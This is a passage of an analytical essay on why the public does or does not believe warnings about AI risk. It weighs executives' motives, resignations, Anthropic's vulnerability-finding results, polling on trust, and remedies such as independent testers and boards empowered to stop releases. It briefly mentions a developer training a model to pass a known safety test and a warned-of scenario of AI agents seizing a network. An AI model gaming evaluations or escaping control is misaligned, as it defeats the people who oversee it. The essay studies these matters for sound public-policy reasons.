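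The 2017 material contains much the same proposal as the 2026 essay, and Amodei had no leading company to protect at the time, so he probably didn't invent his fears to help Anthropic's listing. But the critics could be right even if his fears are sincere. A sincere person can still choose when to speak, which risks to stress and which remedies to ask for, and can find it easy to believe that the best remedy is one his company can accept. Alexander's evidence is strong against a plot, but much weaker against Serazio or Karpf, who don't allege one.

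The third reply, that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", has some merit. A company that only wanted to hamper its rivals could have found a safer way than telling voters that its product might kill them. Sanders used the companies' own words to argue for a pause and a ban, which would do far more damage to Anthropic than to a small competitor.

On the other hand, Trump had shown little interest in regulating AI, so when the companies asked for regulation in September, they could gain a reputation for caution without much risk of strict rules. Their behaviour would be more informative if Congress were close to passing a law. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 before asking the state to strengthen it, which gives listeners some reason to wait and see how the companies respond to actual bills.

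### When a warning costs the speaker something

Psychologists have long known that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor (*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, 1966). The criminal had almost no influence when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

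Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) explained why speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their expected position in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Listeners predict what a speaker will say from the speaker's background and audience, and attribute the message to bias if it matches their prediction. If the speaker says the opposite, they look for another explanation, and the obvious one is that the facts compelled it. In the experiment, a speech in favour of protecting the environment was more convincing when people had expected the speaker to favour business.

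The criminal who wanted stronger courts was more credible because everyone could see what he stood to lose. An AI executive's warning that AI is dangerous doesn't get this advantage from listeners who accept Serazio's argument, even though it also appears to go against the executive's interests. They think Amodei stands to gain, so his warning is exactly what they would expect an AI company to say.

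An AI executive's warning is stronger evidence of sincerity if warnings hurt business than if they attract investors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of executives who believe their models are dangerous would say so in public. If warnings hurt business, perhaps only 10% of executives who don't believe it would say the same. A warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 8, and should raise a listener's confidence that the executive is sincere from 50% to 89%. If warnings attract investors, perhaps 70% of executives who don't believe it would also issue one, and a warning should raise the listener's confidence from 50% to only 53%.

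Two people who reason equally well can therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same essay, because they disagree about what is good for Anthropic's business. Repeating the warning in stronger words won't settle this, since they also make better advertising. To convince sceptics, a developer has to do something that an insincere company wouldn't find worthwhile, such as delaying a profitable model while its competitors carry on. OpenAI's training pause is the right sort of evidence, though outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up.

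Hubinger's second statement fits the advertising theory much worse than his first. Saying that your technology could kill everyone may impress an investor, but admitting that you don't have a plan is harder to turn into a sales pitch, especially for a company whose reputation rests on being careful. Journalists put the extinction figure in their headlines, but the admission is more credible because it is what Anthropic would least like to hear from its own staff.

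### Those who leave and those who stay

Employees who resign can show more simply that they mean it, by giving up money. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Alexander thinks this probably cost him millions of dollars. Coxon also said that he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't advertising himself to another AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

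Amodei and Hubinger kept their jobs. Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Many listeners find that contradictory, because they think anyone who really expected a serious chance of extinction would stop. Amodei's answer is that if careful companies stop, others will build the same systems, including authoritarian governments. A person could honestly believe this, but someone who only wanted to keep a very good job would say the same thing, so listeners can infer little about sincerity from a developer's decision to stay.

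But resigning doesn't make anyone better informed. Coxon trained models and did not lead a safety team. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly in this industry. Executives have newer information and can be held to their statements, but they have more reasons to slant them. The two kinds of speaker are most convincing together. When Coxon said the companies weren't acting responsibly, a sceptic could put it down to one man's disappointment. That became harder once Hubinger, who still worked there, confirmed that Coxon was right about the danger.

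Even this combination has limits, because friends and colleagues can share a mistake. People often join Anthropic because they already worry about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who started with different views.

### Anthropic's list of software flaws

One alarm that Anthropic raised in 2026 could be partly checked, unlike a forecast of extinction, which nobody can check in time to learn from it. On 7 April, the company announced that its Mythos model had found "thousands" of serious flaws in important software. It would let selected partners use the model to find and repair such flaws, in an effort called Project Glasswing. The announcement was both a warning about what AI could now do to computer security and an advertisement for Mythos.

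Anthropic later published a running list of its findings in open-source software, which anyone can inspect. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through the figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The German site KIberblick then compared his review with Anthropic's own dashboard in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). The position at the start of November was:

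| | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which a repair had been published | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" on Anthropic's list | 217 |

Garrity used the last figure and called the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick preferred 629 because it includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Both numbers are small compared with 37,966. Both reviewers had a stake in the findings, since VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and KIberblick runs a competing AI scanner.

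The small number of repairs, however, is poor evidence that the flaws were imaginary or that Anthropic exaggerated the threat. Anthropic says that its checkers judged 94.2% of the findings they examined to be genuine, though this rate covers only 17% of all findings and counts as genuine both duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to repair. The bottleneck was human labour. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidates by October but had reviewed only about 6,000. If most of the unrepaired flaws are real, the danger is greater than if they had been repaired.

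There is better evidence that Anthropic exaggerated how serious the flaws were. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Other projects benefited more. Claude found 493 issues in 25 open-source projects, and some of these findings led to repairs in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, according to Ticong (2026) in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*.

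A rough calculation suggests that the April claim could still hold. If 94.2% of the 6,376 checked findings are genuine, there are about 6,000 genuine flaws. If the maintainers' lower ratings hold for all of them, about 3,000 are serious, which is still "thousands". The duplicates would reduce the number, and the maintainers may not have rated a typical sample. Anthropic therefore seems to have been broadly right that its models could find serious flaws in large numbers, but to have overstated how many of their findings were serious.

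Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the project's purpose was to report flaws before criminals found them, so one would expect a low rate of attacks whether the warning was exaggerated or effective.

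## Who could be believed when raising the next alarm?

Anthropic published its list of software flaws, so outsiders could count them. Most warnings about AI contain nothing to count, so listeners have to rely on how much they trust the speaker. People in the United States trust independent experts on AI much more than companies or governments, yet many also seem to believe the companies' warnings.

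### Whom Americans trust on AI

The broadest comparison comes from an AI company. For Anthropic (2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. They said whom they trusted to make decisions about the development and use of AI:

| | Share who trust them |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
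| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic had no obvious reason to want this result, which put its own industry last. But the label "independent experts" favors the experts by telling people that they have nothing to gain. A professor with a consulting contract might be trusted less. The published figures also leave out campaign groups, and nobody appears to have polled the public on campaigners alongside the other groups.

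By September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, American adults' trust in the leaders of AI companies was very low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 3% trusted them a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, and 45% not at all.

A December 2025 Fox News poll looks better for the industry. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the tech industry, more than chose state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%), though 61% chose some part of government. A voter might also want engineers in charge because they understand the technology, without believing what tech companies say about it.

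A Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 came closest to asking whether the warnings are sincere. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Serazio's suspicion that warnings of doom are a sales pitch is therefore a minority view, at least in its cruder form, though some of the other 74% may have had no opinion or thought the motives were mixed. Steve Dowling, a former tech executive, described such talk as "part fundraising" and probably a little part ego, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026).

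The Quinnipiac and Politico results suggest that people can distrust a speaker without dismissing the warning. Even if everyone who called the warnings a stunt also distrusted the companies' leaders, 48% of Americans would still distrust the leaders without calling the warnings a stunt. This figure is rough because the polls used different samples. The results fit Evan Greer's advice to distrust the billionaires but take the danger seriously.

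### Worry is not belief in the person warning

Americans are worried about AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a similar figure from Politico's survey. In October, 64% told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

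Public worry about AI is weak evidence that the people who gave the warnings are highly credible, because someone can worry about AI without having heard of Coxon or Amodei. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, months before the September warnings. Fortune reported that opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. People who fear for their electricity bill or their job may welcome any argument for slowing AI down, including one about extinction.

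The public's main fear also differs from the one AI safety advocates stress. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

Poll results also depend heavily on wording. Politico's 63% covers everyone who saw at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected AI to wipe out humanity but had other priorities. This is little help to someone trying to raise an alarm, because these voters either don't fully believe what they told the pollster or think nothing can be done.

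Still, these polls are some evidence against the fear that premature warnings would leave the public unable to take the danger seriously. The level of worry shows no cry-wolf effect, but real incidents could be hiding one by raising worry while the warners lose credibility. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to give randomly chosen people the same warning under different speakers' names.

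### Motives and competence

The psychologists Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher proposed in 2003 that people trust the competence of a source of advice about risk if its past advice was good, and separately trust its motives if it seems to share their values.

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested this on 152 students in London. The students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking ecstasy. For each activity they saw one estimate from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. One adviser's estimates had a typical error of 5%, and the other's 20%. The students were shown the true figure after each of their first 16 answers, so they could learn which adviser was better, but they got no feedback on the next 16.

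The researchers had also asked the students whether they agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". They then presented one adviser as agreeing with the student on all five and the other as disagreeing on all five. Students relied more on the accurate adviser, but they also relied more on the like-minded one, even though these opinions had little to do with the risks of hang-gliding. Neither effect changed the size of the other.

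The students gave surprisingly little weight to accuracy. On a scale where 50% means equal reliance on both advisers, they relied on the more accurate one 58% to 61%. The statistically ideal way of combining the estimates would have put this at about 94%. Their stated trust was even less sensitive to accuracy, at 55% to 57%. If people learn so little from 16 immediate corrections, they will probably learn even less from the scattered record of AI predictions.

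Siegrist and colleagues found signs that a good record counts for less when a hazard is unfamiliar. In a survey about electromagnetic fields, a source's past performance was only weakly linked to people's trust in its competence, which they seemed to judge by the source's motives instead. A later study found that the weak link was instead between trust in competence and willingness to cooperate. Either weak link would reduce the influence of past performance on what people do.

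AI is still an unfamiliar hazard for most people. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), few Americans considered themselves experts, and just under half could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans. Someone who can't judge whether a warning is technically sound will probably ask who benefits from it.

This is a problem for AI researchers in particular. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked panels of American adults to rate scientists from 1 to 5. Overall, AI scientists scored below both climate scientists and scientists in general. These are some of the ratings from February 2025, when 1,716 people took part (higher is more favourable):

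| | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |

The gap in trustworthiness was more than twice the gap in competence. People mostly accept that AI scientists are competent but doubt that they work for the public's benefit, and more technical detail in a warning won't remove that doubt.

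### Four possible messengers

Academics who don't work for AI companies come closest to the "independent experts" whom 43% of Americans trust. They may still suffer from the poor ratings of AI scientists, because many people probably take "AI scientist" to mean a company employee. An academic can reduce this confusion by saying early who funds the research. Academics also tend to have less access to the newest models, so an honest one will often have to say that the companies hold the most important evidence.

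Company insiders have that access, and few people doubt their competence, but many doubt their motives. In a May 2026 poll, 78% of Americans said AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances (CBS News, 2026). An insider who resigns and gives up shares can ease suspicion that money is the motive, but soon loses the access that made the warning valuable.

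Campaigners depend most on shared values, because few of them have a record that anyone can check. Those values are becoming political. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If conservatives come to see AI safety as a liberal cause, they may discount a campaigner's warning even if it is accurate.

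Views of AI scientists had not split sharply along political lines by early 2025. Walter and colleagues found that political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in people's views of them, compared with 31% for climate scientists. So campaigners have a good reason to recruit well-known conservatives soon, while people on both sides are still willing to listen.

Government testers could in principle have both access and independence. The federal government has been working with major AI companies so that its experts can test the most advanced systems, according to a question in a June 2026 survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026). These testers have no stake in the models' success, but they share their employer's reputation. Two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *most Americans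 doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A testing laboratory might face less of this distrust, since those questions were about policy and regulation, not technical work. But it would answer to a president who has called talk of AI wiping out humanity a hoax. If its testers said a model was safe, listeners might wonder whether they had been free to say otherwise. An alarm from the same testers would be more convincing, because their employer would not want to hear it.

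No single group scores well on both motives and competence, so the most credible alarm would probably come from several groups at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a company says its new model is dangerous, and that outside testers who try to reproduce the problem confirm 80% of real dangers and 10% of false alarms. A listener who thought the danger 50% likely should be 89% confident after the testers confirm it, without having to decide whether the company is honest. Confirmation adds little if the testers are unlikely to find the company wrong. If they rely on the company's own data and confirm 60% of false alarms, the same listener should be only 57% confident.

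### How sure should a warner sound?

In experiments reported in *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested the common assumption that people who want to influence others should sound certain against the view that overconfidence backfires once listeners discover it. Accurate advisers gained credibility by showing confidence, but advisers who were confident and inaccurate got low ratings. *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, a paper on the same question, reports that inaccurate advisers were more credible when they expressed less confidence.

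These results support calibration, which means being confident when one is likely to be right and hesitant when one isn't. But calibration helps an adviser only if listeners know how accurate that adviser has been. According to *Unconvinced but Persuaded*, people go back to trusting confidence when calibration becomes hard to judge. Claims about AI are usually very hard to check, if they can be checked at all. Someone who confidently warns or reassures can therefore win the argument long before anyone knows who was correct, so the forum reader who said that hedged language never produces urgent action may be right about the short run.

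Even listeners who correct for overconfidence don't correct enough. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* describes an experiment in which people discounted advisers who were overconfident in general, but the reported coefficients imply they did so only about 40% as much as they should have. They also paid too little attention to changes in an adviser's confidence from one question to the next, which were highly predictive.

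People who warn about AI could make their warnings more credible by also saying when a model seems harmless. If a researcher sounds equally alarmed by every new model, listeners can't tell which one to fear. A researcher who said the last three models were probably harmless will get more attention by calling the fourth dangerous. This would also answer critics' strongest complaint about AI safety advocates, that they raise the alarm about everything. Most advocates say little about models that don't worry them, perhaps because a mistaken reassurance would be so embarrassing.

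Stating the odds helps in the long run. It improved decisions in the road-salting and token experiments, and admitting that a danger was unlikely reduced blame in the studies by Caviola and colleagues. But giving a number can draw immediate criticism. When Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people treated it as a "nightmare communications gaffe" or as calculated fear marketing. He faced some of the criticism that a false alarm would bring before anyone could know whether he was wrong.

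People probably accept a probability more easily when it comes with a reason to act on it. "There is a 10% chance, and here is what we would do about it" gives listeners something to judge. Hubinger admitted there was no plan when giving his number, which was honest but left people with little to do except panic or dismiss the warning.

### Deciding in advance what counts as wrong

A warner can also limit later arguments by saying beforehand what would show that the warning was mistaken. When Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could seize the internet, he could have said how much longer companies needed to spend on safeguards, and what share of the machines in a closed copy of a large network the agents would have to capture. The warning is about what agents could do, so outside testers could run that trial in September 2027, when his year is up, without waiting for an actual attack.

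Fixed criteria protect the warner as well as the audience. Without them, critics can recast a proposed rule as a prediction, as they did with the 2023 letter asking for a pause. A warner who has set criteria can respond by pointing to the original statement. Developers could set criteria for their assurances too, by stating before a release which results would make them withdraw the model.

However, a detailed test for whether a model can help make a weapon may be dangerous to publish. A company that knows the exact test can also train its model to pass it. And the method can test only the smaller steps that might lead to extinction, not a forecast of extinction itself.

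The nuclear plant experiment and the specialists' kindness to Hamilton suggest that it helps to admit quickly when a claim proves wrong. Researchers who do so could stand out, because Walter and colleagues' participants gave scientists in general only 2.96 out of 5 for taking responsibility, and AI scientists 2.85. This was one of the smallest gaps between the two groups, which suggests that the public sees weak accountability as a fault of science in general.

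A correction has to reach the people who heard the error. If a campaigner posts a false claim to a million followers and corrects it in a reply that 2,000 people see, most of the audience will still believe the claim or, if they hear about the error from a critic, think the campaigner hid the truth.

### A board that can close the plant

Only one item of good news in Slovic's nuclear study had a strong effect on trust. It described an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe, and 38.4% of the students rated its effect on their trust 6 or 7 out of 7. Some bad news reduced trust more than the board increased it. For example, 50.0% of the students gave those ratings to news of poor health near the plant.

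The board probably worked because it addressed both motives and competence. Its members didn't profit from the plant, and the residents and environmentalists among them were likely to share the neighbours' concerns. Members could inspect the plant, and the managers couldn't ignore them. A board that could only publish advice would have left people depending on the managers' goodwill.

The public wants something similar for AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. But when Anthropic's survey asked people to choose their top three measures from a list, 29% picked "independent watchdogs with real power". More people chose putting safety before growth (44%) or legal liability, which would punish companies after the harm was done (47%).

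Anthropic has promised outside evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop. That access would make them more competent, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. The company's proposed framework for legislation would let the government block or recall dangerous AI systems, but only a fifth of Americans trust the government with decisions about AI. More people might believe a board with public members as well as technical experts, though nobody has tested this for AI.

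If a board of evaluators had the power to stop a model and didn't use it, the public would reasonably take that as an assurance that the model is safe. The board could then lose credibility by stopping a harmless model or by letting a dangerous one through, and it would have to explain its threshold for stopping models before either happened.

### Warnings that nobody gives

All these measures are meant to make warnings more reliable, but penalizing false alarms heavily can also stop people from giving good ones. The best-known example is climate science. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, were more often biased towards caution, because their projections had underestimated several important effects of global warming. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it came partly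 from scientific norms of restraint and moderation, which make a scientist seem less scientific for making a dramatic claim, even a correct one.

Something similar could be happening in AI, since the researchers Caviola and colleagues surveyed worried about criticism for warning of an unlikely catastrophe. Todd found that AI experts have also underestimated recent progress, which matches the climate pattern. But fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation for these underestimates, because many of the forecasts came from surveys that reported only a median answer. Researchers risked little by giving a bold answer, and may simply have been wrong.

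Evidence that people hold back advice to protect their credibility is better in other settings. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint investment in which each person's investment was worth more if others invested too. A leader had private information about the likely returns and could recommend investing, but often stood to gain more than the followers did. Leaders sometimes chose not to recommend a potentially profitable investment so that they would keep their ability to persuade. AI executives are in a similar position because they know more than their audience and people suspect them of having more to gain.

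A young researcher who finds something startling may reasonably publish a few unsurprising results first, so that others take the startling one seriously. But if the danger is real and close, the warning may come too late. And if many careful people do the same, the remaining warnings will come mostly from people who care less about being right.

Punishing honest false alarms harshly can make the warnings people hear less reliable. Suppose 100 researchers have something alarming to report, and half of them are careful. If they all speak, half of the warnings come from careful people. If 40 of the careful ones keep quiet for fear of punishment, only 10 of the remaining 60 warnings, or 17%, come from careful people. A reasonable listener will then trust warnings less, which gives the remaining careful researchers another reason to say nothing.

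One remedy is to let researchers report a danger without being publicly identified with the warning. They could give probabilities in a survey of experts, or take their evidence privately to outside testers, who would publish only what they could confirm. The drawback is that anonymous sources don't risk their reputations, and no single person can be questioned about a group median. Testers would also need to treat unconfirmed reports as normal, because researchers who expect trouble whenever a report isn't confirmed will wait for overwhelming evidence before reporting anything.

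Listeners can help by asking how much anyone could have known at the time. An expert who says "I don't know" may look less competent than one who guesses, even when the question has no answer yet. If people punish only wrong answers, experts who don't know have a reason to bluff. They are more likely to admit uncertainty if the audience understands that the question was hard.
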